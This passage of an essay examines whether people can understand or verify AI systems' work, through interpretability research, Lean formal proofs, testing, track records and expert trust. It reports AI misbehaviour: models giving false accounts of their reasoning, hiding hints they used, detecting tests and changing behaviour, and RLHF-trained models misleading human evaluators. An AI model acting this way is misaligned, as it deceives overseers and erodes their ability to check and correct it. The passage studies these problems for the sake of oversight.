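The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, or three o'clock, which is the correct answer to 8 + 7 on a clock. To pick an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. So 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

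With 113 numbers on the dial, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several clocks, with hands that turn at different speeds. If a hand goes round 35 times over the 113 numbers, these neighbours score only −0.37. Adding up the scores from all the clocks makes the right answer stand out. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Its answers were ruined when they deleted the parts that used the speeds they had identified, but were unharmed when they deleted the rest.

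This success counts against a strong reading of Fazi's claim. The network had learned textbook trigonometry that nobody had given it. But the network was tiny and the task had a known answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found that other networks trained on the same kind of sum used a different procedure, so researchers who have read one network can't assume that the next works the same way.

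Large language models can add too, although no engineer wrote a procedure for it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Another set dealt only with the last digits, where 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

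When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. The tracing found no sign that it had used this method. The likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, but learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate. People therefore need to check its account of its method as they would any other output. A wrong account hardly matters for a sum, but an engineer who asks a model why it deleted a database might get an equally plausible one and fix the wrong thing.

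### How much of a large model anyone can read

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Even on those prompts, the method captured only part of the calculation, and a person could need hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. The model they studied is now old and the tools have improved, but models have also grown and do far longer tasks. An investigator who needs to explain a particular failure can't choose a prompt on which the method works.

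Reading what a model writes before its answer takes much less work. Many models now produce pages of intermediate reasoning, which overseers can search for signs of trouble. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how complete this reasoning was. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model switched to the answer that the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Such reasoning can still be useful. A model that needs many written steps to do something harmful will probably leave traces of them, whereas it can use a hint without writing anything down. But overseers can't count on written reasoning staying as easy to monitor as it is now. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its flagship model,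 GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor.

Other researchers are studying how much of a model's internal activity could be put into words. Pierucci and colleagues describe July 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues on representations that a model can verbalise. Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian Lens, identifies patterns of activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in the text. They call the collection of these patterns J-space, and it makes up only a specific part of the model's internal activity. Another technique translates a model's activity into ordinary sentences, then tries to reconstruct the activity from those sentences alone, and the errors in the reconstruction measure what the sentences left out.

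People may still be able to understand what lies outside J-space. A cyclist can't say much about how she balances, but physicists can. Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger possibility, that models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They argue that all finite descriptions can be put in a list (first those of one letter, then those of two, and so on), whereas an idealised, infinite set of internal states has too many properties to list, so some of these properties must lack a description. The mathematics is sound, but a real computer stores each number to a limited precision and has only finitely many states, so every property of it does have a finite description, though perhaps an absurdly long one. The argument also doesn't show that any trained model uses a distinction people can't grasp, and Pierucci and colleagues say themselves that this is an empirical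 question.

They also point out that researchers could locate such a representation, measure when it is active and establish what happens when they suppress it, without being able to say what it means. This might be enough for repair. If suppressing pattern 4,017 reliably stops a model from leaking passwords, an engineer can suppress it without knowing what it means, although she would be less sure what else she had disabled than if she understood it.

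### Proofs that some explanations do not exist

Roman Yampolskiy thinks that better tools will not solve the problem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that people call something "impossible" both when someone has proved it impossible from stated axioms and when they merely can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy says he is looking for proofs of impossibility.

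Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about advanced systems. The first, unexplainability, is that some decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. He gives the example of a network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts with their weights is accurate but useless. One that gives only the two most important facts is clear, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

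To turn this into an impossibility result, he treats explaining as a kind of compression. An explanation has to be shorter than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, and no method can shorten every string of data without losing something. With three binary digits one can write 8 different strings, but only 7 strings are shorter, counting the empty one. In general there are 2ᴺ strings of length N and only

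1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1

shorter ones, so at least one string has nothing shorter to stand for it.

This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that any machine decision corresponds to one. The proof also applies only if an explanation must preserve everything, which explanations almost never do. Yampolskiy points out that people cannot explain how they recognise a face. If his standard makes most human decisions unexplainable too, we can't use it to show what is especially worrying about machines.

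His other proof uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It maps decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a machine reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that the program leads to that decision. There may be no proof that the decision was right, but then the machine has no such proof either, and its output is a guess. Yampolskiy concedes that his mapping might not preserve the meaning of the decisions. This is a large concession because many decisions, such as whether to grant a mortgage, are not questions about the natural numbers.

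He is more convincing when he isn't trying to prove things. Any network could in principle be turned into an enormous tree of "if" statements, and he observes that people could then read it without understanding it. Some explanations may be too long for anyone to get through. That is plausible, but it depends on human patience and memory, and how often it holds would have to be measured. One of his own examples supports the opposite view. A chess program could show that sacrificing its queen forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a decent player could follow the line even if she would never have found it.

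Results on how much computation it takes to find explanations are more modest and more secure. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, started from precise questions, such as which is the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision, whatever the other facts may be. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a steady job, a good income and no past defaults. If an applicant meets all three, the smallest set that guarantees her loan has two facts, such as her job and her income. Trying every possible set is easy with three facts but infeasible with a hundred, because there are then 2¹⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰.

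For a model that only weighs and adds its inputs, a fast method finds the smallest set. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem belongs to a class that almost all computer scientists believe has no fast general method. They also showed that finding the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision is hard for neural networks and easy for the simpler model. That change is close to what Kleinberg and Mullainathan's refused borrower wanted to know.

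These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and they assume that nobody will find fast methods for a large family of problems for which people have sought them without success for half a century. A bank could often find a fairly small change quickly, without knowing whether it is the smallest. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also hard for decision trees, which people usually regard as the most readable models. So a problem that is hard for a computer in the worst case can still give a person little trouble with a particular tree.

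### Enough explanation to act on

Despite these limits, an incomplete explanation can still be good enough. The engineers who studied Thompson's circuit never fully learned how it kept time, but they were able to conclude that long-term trouble was very unlikely. They had worried that a circuit that had passed only short tests might run well for months and then suddenly misbehave. They found that every high half-cycle of the input wave returned the entire circuit to the same stable state, so a fault could not build up over time.

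They could do so because they knew which question to ask. A partial explanation is riskier when people don't yet know where the problem is. Suppose an explanation of a lending model matches the model's behaviour in 9,000 of 10,000 decisions, and 100 of the 10,000 decisions are serious mistakes. All 100 mistakes could be among the 1,000 decisions that the explanation gets wrong. This is rather likely if the model makes its mistakes in unusual cases and the explanation describes the usual ones.

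The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) used a similar point to argue against explaining black boxes at all, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she argued, nobody would need the model itself. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly must be wrong somewhere, and people can't be sure where. She proposed building models that people can read from the start. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use and that can draw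 on more than 130 factors.

The rule may well be unfair, but a defendant's lawyer can see what to object to, such as the part about young men. Errors in the defendant's record are also easy to spot, because the model uses only three facts about her. Rudin denied that people generally have to give up accuracy to get a model they can check like this, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as ages and counts. If she is right, that undercuts premise 1 for loans, parole and much of medicine.

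But her evidence comes from problems whose data fit in a table. Nobody has built a readable model that writes software or plays Go as well as the best neural networks, and a language model has no short list of meaningful inputs. Premise 1 therefore holds for the systems that do the most open-ended work, whose procedures people can read only in fragments. In lending or sentencing, however, institutions that use an opaque model have often chosen to do so and could replace it.

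## Checking a result without understanding it

The strongest objection to premise 2 is that people can check a machine's results without understanding how it produced them. A bank that uses an opaque lending model, for example, may say it doesn't need to understand the model because it can judge whether the model works by how many borrowers repay. This objection doesn't refute the premise, which allows for independent checks. But if people can check most of the important work that machines do, the rest of the argument applies to little of that work.

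For some results the objection is plainly right. Suppose a machine outputs that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Finding the two factors takes some work, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer without knowing how the machine found it. Mathematicians got a more significant example in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a set of polynomial formulas meets a certain condition, other polynomial formulas can always undo it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, that a brief calculation can verify. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that, presented like this, it looks like a "massive miracle", and wrote an explanation of it as an exercise for himself. A person who does the calculation knows that the conjecture is false, even if she can't see why such a counterexample should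 exist.

Few results have such a short check. For the others, people have to rely on a formal proof, tests, or the machine's track record.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical argument step by step. In Lean, a popular one, the user states a theorem in a formal language and then supplies a proof, in which every step has to follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. A small part of the program, the kernel, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that this works so well because a mistake in finding the proof can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts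 to study, unlike a language model.

Users also have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because Lean establishes that it follows from the axioms but cannot check whether it is the statement they had in mind. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) points out that a proof assistant will accept a perfect proof of a slightly different theorem.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example that needs only school algebra. In simplified form, a textbook lets *n* be the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the sum of two whole numbers. There is no such number, because every *n* equals *n* + 0. The book then defines

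r = 1 / (n + 1)

and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Since *n* doesn't exist, neither does *r*, and the statement is about nothing. But Lean's usual operation for "the smallest member of this set" returns 0 when the set is empty. So *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and the statement turns into

(1 + 1)² = 1² + 2 × 1 + 1

which is true, and Lean accepts it. Lean has made no error here. The translator replaced a meaningless sentence with a true one.

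The textbook example is harmless. But suppose an engineer wants a proof that the longest alarm delay in a power station is under two seconds. If the formal version describes the alarms wrongly, so that no alarm fits the description, a similar default could set the longest delay to 0 and the proof would succeed.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known case so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's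 *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and another model then translated it into Lean in 17 hours. The written proof has 166 pages and the Lean version 616,000 lines. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, wrote soon afterwards that, as far as anyone had said publicly, no human had read the paper in full.

Reports differed on whether this settled the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated it as solved, though with some controversy. IBTimes Australia wrote that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Gamburd reports that the institute said it was contemplating the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". In October, Bastounis and colleagues accepted that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but said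 that nobody should trust the written proof until it has gone through the same peer review as any other.

The theorem also needs careful reading. The Clay Institute will accept a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, which allow an outside force, a flow can break down. OpenAI claims C and D, with a smooth force, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* That answers the institute's question. But a reader told that fluids can "blow up" may well picture water with no outside force on it, and whether that can happen still seems to be open. She could trust Lean completely and still be wrong about what OpenAI had proved.

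Bastounis and colleagues compared two passages of the paper with the Lean code and found that neither matched. In one, the paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in Lean needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. In the other, which concerns the fluid's pressure, both the limit and the method used to derive it are different. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, but Lean checked the 616,000 lines of code, not the 166-page paper that most people who want to understand the result will read.

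Mismatches like these are to be expected when a model keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues tried this on a small scale with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave it a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more, with a bad proof that incorrectly rewrote the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original gives 1 and the rewritten version gives −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct version, (x + 1)(x − 1)². That proof establishes the theorem, but a person who wanted to check her own reasoning could wrongly take Lean's approval to mean that her reasoning was sound.

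### Seven hundred manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics manuscripts. Press reports gave the number as 722, while Eigner and colleagues count 719, in 372 families. According to the collection's description, about 42% of the main results have Lean versions, and some of the others "could have issues". So most of the main results have no formal check, and there are far too many manuscripts for human referees to read in a reasonable time.

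Nobody seems to have systematically measured how often a Lean version fails to match its informal claim. The closest thing to a figure comes from an argument on a forum. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one of the books, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Another user looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the AI had apparently proved exactly the results that were already in Lean's library. These are comments by annoyed experts on particular books, and the other books may be better. Besides relying on Lean, Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, mainly by asking other AI systems, but those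 checks failed to stop the errors.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a definition in a text refers to anything, so no program can be a perfect translator. Like the impossibility results about explanations, this concerns the worst case, so a careful reader can still notice that every whole number is the sum of two whole numbers.

Eigner and colleagues suggest some ways to make such readers' work easier. The researcher settles the wording of the claim before any tool runs, so that nobody can swap it unnoticed for an easier one. Afterwards someone translates the formal version back into a plain sentence and compares it with the original claim. Someone also changes one assumption at a time and runs the check again. If the proof still passes without an assumption that ought to matter, the proof never used it, and the formal statement probably isn't the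 intended one. An ambiguous claim gets a separate check for each reading. "The largest value is 0.37", for example, could mean exactly 0.37 or 0.37 after rounding. In Eigner and colleagues' own small trial, an ambiguous claim was true on one reading and false on the other.

A person still has to decide which reading the author meant, which requires some knowledge of mathematics. Formal proof therefore reduces the expertise people need, often enormously, but doesn't eliminate it. The shorter the statement is compared with the proof, the greater the reduction. A child can understand the statement of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, but the full specification of a hospital's computer system might be as hard to read as the system itself.

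### The theorem nobody surveyed

The proof of the four-colour theorem was the first famous one that people accepted without reading all of it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists.

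In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof from beginning to end, but nobody had done so for the four-color theorem. Mathematicians accepted the computer's part because they believed computers are reliable, and that belief rests on experience rather than logic. He imagined a Martian genius named Simon who at first gives ordinary proofs and later only reports that he has checked a result himself. If mathematicians trusted him, "Simon says" would become an accepted method of proof. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer had the same form, except that people have better evidence that computers are reliable than they would have for Simon.

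Many of his contemporaries were less troubled. Two years after the proof, Haken told a congress that the computer could print out every step on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Gamburd thinks this attitude was reasonable, because people had devised the strategy and understood it, and had left only the tedious part to the machine. But he expects AI systems to produce proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that Lean accepts, with no extra reward for readable ones. That may well happen, but the Navier–Stokes paper isn't an example, because he grants that people can presumably still read it.

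Careful reading by people, though, has a rather poor record of establishing whether a theorem is true. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. In 1981, a student reading part of Appel and Haken's proof found a significant error in the portion that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken corrected it, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole theorem with a proof assistant. Tymoczko was right that people lose something when they stop surveying proofs, but they mostly lose an understanding of why the theorem holds. That understanding would help them prove something similar or work out what still holds if an assumption turns out to be false.

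### What a passed test shows

Most of what machines produce has no proof of correctness, so engineers test it by running it. Unlike a proof, which covers every case, a test covers only one. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Engineers test a sample instead, which can miss rare faults. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Intel estimated that this would happen in about one of every nine billion random divisions. The cause was simple, a few missing entries in a table, but someone had to divide numbers that triggered the error before anyone could notice it.

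A little arithmetic shows how much a clean test record is worth. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.3% and *n* at 1,000, this comes to about 5%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, people can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. In general, *n* tests without a failure give the same confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. A system that makes a million decisions a year could still fail nearly 3,000 times a year. For the most dangerous systems, testing would take far too long. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could show by testing that a program meets the sort of standard used for aircraft, one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, this would take 3 billion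 hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 340 years.

Even this arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Thompson's evolved circuit distinguished its two tones almost perfectly until he warmed the chip with a light bulb. Pelleriti and colleagues found that programs can also overfit their tests. Eigner and colleagues note that when researchers wrote more thorough tests for a standard set of programming problems, a substantial share of the machine-written solutions previously counted as correct failed them.

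Engineers can combine proofs with tests. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes how, working alone with ordinary consumer subscriptions, he directed a group of AI agents for five weeks to produce a small processor and the software to run on it. He then submitted the design for manufacture. No person reviewed any of the proofs or wrote any of the code that describes the hardware. All the figures are Hickey's own. He has worked on formal verification for decades, so other people might not manage the same.

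Lean checked only part of the processor. The first version that Hickey submitted had 902 flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit, and 288 of them (31.9%) came from parts that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from hardware code that the agents had written. Later in the process, other programs compared successive versions of the circuit by searching for any input that would make two of them behave differently. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered his records, but this is true almost by definition, since Lean rejects incorrect proofs. During two weeks of the mathematical work that preceded the processor, the agents and their checks caught about 250 other errors, such as claims that went further than the measurements behind them. He concludes that the errors are in the statements and the designs, so he focuses his own attention there. This took a lot of his time, and in one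 stretch of just under five days he worked for about 37 hours.

To make the statements easier to read, Hickey has the agents write a simplified version of each theorem and prove in Lean that it follows from the full one. Someone who reads only the simplified version may miss part of what the agents proved, but she won't believe anything they didn't prove. She still can't learn from it whether the processor is the one she needed. Nobody can test how the physical chip behaves when hot until it exists, and the supplier expects to deliver it in May 2027.

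Testing can also support a proof that few people are able to follow. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) tested a very demanding proof about chains of quantum particles. The proof's central step constructs a transformation piece by piece, and they ran a version of that construction on a computer for chains of up to 32 particles. The results agreed with the proof. They also found that the proof was cautious. In the cases they could compare, one probability was at least a million times higher than the minimum the proof guarantees. They suggest testing proofs written by AI in the same way, even ones that have passed a formal check. A calculation on 32 particles can't establish a claim about chains of every length, but a physicist who can't follow the proof can still repeat the calculation.

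### Trusting the record

Medicine offers the best case for relying on a track record alone. Doctors prescribe a drug if a careful trial shows that patients do better with it, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London saw no reason to demand more of a program that reads scans. He drew reassurance from cases like aspirin, which Zittrain counted as intellectual debt. Another is lithium, which doctors have given for decades to steady patients' moods. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) adds general anaesthesia, which surgeons used for more than a century without fully knowing how it works.

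He also thought that explanations in medicine are often wrong, so people who insist on them may get worse treatment. A famous case supports him. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. Doctors understood why this should work, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, the patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

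Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this position a philosophical basis in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They drew on reliabilism, the view that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that mostly produces true ones. A woman who reads 39°C on a thermometer has good reason to think she has a fever, even if she doesn't know how thermometers work. Durán and Jongsma argued that doctors can likewise be justified in believing the output of an opaque program if there is enough evidence that the program is reliable. The evidence could include formal checks and tests, the program's past successes and failures, and expert judgment. They didn't think this settled what a doctor should do. For example, a patient may not want an operation even if the program is right that it would add a year to their life.

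This is a good defence of programs that read scans, because a biopsy or a few months' wait will usually show whether the patient had cancer. But the defence is only as good as these independent checks, because they establish the program's track record.

A program's record contains too few rare events to show how well it handles them. Suppose a program has read 100,000 scans, and one patient in 50,000 has a dangerous disease. The record would contain about two patients with the disease. The program could have missed both and still been right about the disease in 99.998% of cases.

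A record can also stop being relevant once people act on it. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model that people could read had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used the model to send these patients home, some would probably have died. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same thing, or something worse, and they could not have seen it.

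A proper trial would have caught the problem, as London could reply. If hospitals had let the network make decisions for a random half of their patients, they would have noticed the deaths among those with asthma. London wanted each system strictly tested for the particular task it would perform. But a trial shows only how one version of a system performs in one set of conditions. Unlike an aspirin tablet, which is the same today as it was last year, a system can change. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the last version.

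Heidari and Mohseni also warn that a system's accuracy may not carry over to a new field, but they don't want to hold back treatments that work. They would let doctors use a treatment that has passed its trials, and they would label it as verified but not yet understood and make explaining it a priority. They admit that the people working on the explanation could otherwise be looking for another treatment.

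### Plans that nobody can check in time

People don't need to understand how a result was produced if they can say in advance what would count as a good one and find out soon enough whether they got it. Much of mathematics meets this condition, as do circuit logic, many programs and most medical scans. Where the evidence is missing, people can sometimes pay to get it. For example, a bank could lend to a random 1% of the applicants its model rejects. It would lose some money but learn whether the model was turning away good customers.

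Other decisions have no agreed standard to check against. Wood and Rebera discuss military targeting, where a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully kill, but miss something about the situation that should make a commander hold fire. They argue that machines will lack this kind of judgment because people can't write it down as rules. That doesn't follow, since neural networks learn many things that nobody can write down as rules. But if there are no rules, there is no specification for a commander to verify the system's choice against.

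Long-term policy is even harder to check. In the earlier example, a government receives a machine's thirty-year plan for the country's water. A formal proof could show that the reservoirs will never run dry if rainfall and population stay within certain limits, but not that rainfall and population will stay within them. Engineers could test the plan in a simulation, but it would share many of the same assumptions. The machine might have an excellent record with two-year plans, but that record may not be good evidence about a thirty-year plan. The government also can't run a trial, because it has no other country on which to try the plan first.

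People can check parts of the plan. Engineers can work out whether a dam will hold, and the forecasts can be compared with each year's rainfall. But to decide whether to build the dam at all or move the farms, people have to rely on their own expertise, perhaps with another machine to point out weaknesses in the plan.

People have not been good at planning decades ahead. They don't get to see how their thirty-year plans compare with the alternatives, so they have had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and a machine's plan may well be better than theirs. But when a human planner proposes a dam, other planners can ask for her reasons, discover that she expects the cities to stop growing, and dispute that assumption before the dam is built. If nobody can follow the reasons for a machine's plan, people may not find out that it depends on the same assumption until the cities have grown.

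## Judging a system more expert than its judge

The minister who receives a machine's thirty-year water plan is probably not a hydrologist. She would be in much the same position if two human hydrologists had sent her rival plans, because she couldn't judge their work herself and nobody would know for decades which of them was right. People have always had to trust experts they can't check, and philosophers have asked how to do so sensibly.

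### How a layperson chooses an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree. She can listen to their arguments for their own views and against each other's. She can find out how many other experts agree with each of them. She can check how people who assess experts have rated them, for instance by looking at their degrees. She can ask whether either has an interest in the answer, such as shares in a company that it would affect. Finally, she can look at their track records.

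Goldman knew that each kind of evidence has weaknesses. The minister may not understand the hydrologists' arguments. She can notice that one of them always has a reply while the other goes quiet, but that may only show who is the better debater. Agreement counts for little unless the experts reached their views independently. Suppose each of ten hydrologists is right 60% of the time, and all ten favour the dam. If the minister started with even odds and they made up their minds separately, the odds that they are right are

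(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

If nine of them simply repeat what the tenth taught them, the odds are only 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1.

Goldman had most confidence in track records, but nobody can build one up on thirty-year plans quickly enough to help the minister.

All this evidence gets weaker when the expert is a machine. A language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection. Agreement among a thousand copies of one model may be little better as evidence than one copy's answer. The model has no financial stake in its answers, but its developers want customers to like them and train it accordingly. Its credentials are test scores, and someone has to write and mark the tests.

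With human experts, the minister can rely on hydrologists to check other hydrologists. If the machine is better than every hydrologist, then everyone who assesses it is either less expert than the machine or another machine. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which rates six ways of governing AI, argues that institutions also depend on someone being able to judge the work. Courts could assess a sentencing tool such as COMPAS if the company disclosed how it works. Disclosure helps much less with the most capable models, some of which can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. The ratings are one person's judgments, and Rost admits that the most capable systems in the sample also had some of the weakest institutions overseeing them, so either the systems' capability or the weak oversight could explain the pattern.

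### Trained to win approval

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and engineers build a second model that predicts the ratings, then adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects the people who judge the outputs. In one task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could read the text, the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could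 run it on their own test cases. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs produced before and after the training for 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

| Task and training signal | Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
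| Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely made the outputs more correct, yet evaluators approved more of them. With the first training signal, their judgments were less accurate than random guessing. They spent at least as much time on the later outputs, so they hadn't become lazy.

The models were small ones from 2023 and the time limits were tight, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The programming model was also trained on a substitute for real approval. It was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each program, which imitated how the students checked programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. Developers can do that wherever an automatic check exists, but the minister's water plan has none.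 For work such as designing experiments, which also lacks one, developers still rely largely on ratings by people or by other models, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

### Questioning the machine

A judge who suspects that an answer only looks right can cross-examine the model that gave it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people recruited online to try this. Each person got four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

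The participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. In 72 of the 192 cases where the direct answer was wrong, the participant reached the right one, often after catching the model in a contradiction. But the totals imply that participants also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

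Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no clear benefit overall. In a second study, people searched the web to check a model's long answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The models were already old in 2025, and none of the participants was a specialist. Still, this method of oversight did worse than simply deferring to the machine, and it would have to do better than that to be useful.

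Recchia and colleagues also revisited an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They suspect that those participants gave their own answers when they happened to know something the model didn't, and otherwise deferred to it. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

### Two machines and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A minister can't assess a whole plan for the country's water, but if one system points out that page 40 assumes the cities will stop growing, she can check that page.

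An opponent in a debate may know that the conclusion of a long argument is false but be unable to say which step fails, and each step looks fine to the judge. If an argument has 100 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. Theorists have designed versions of debate meant to deal with such arguments.

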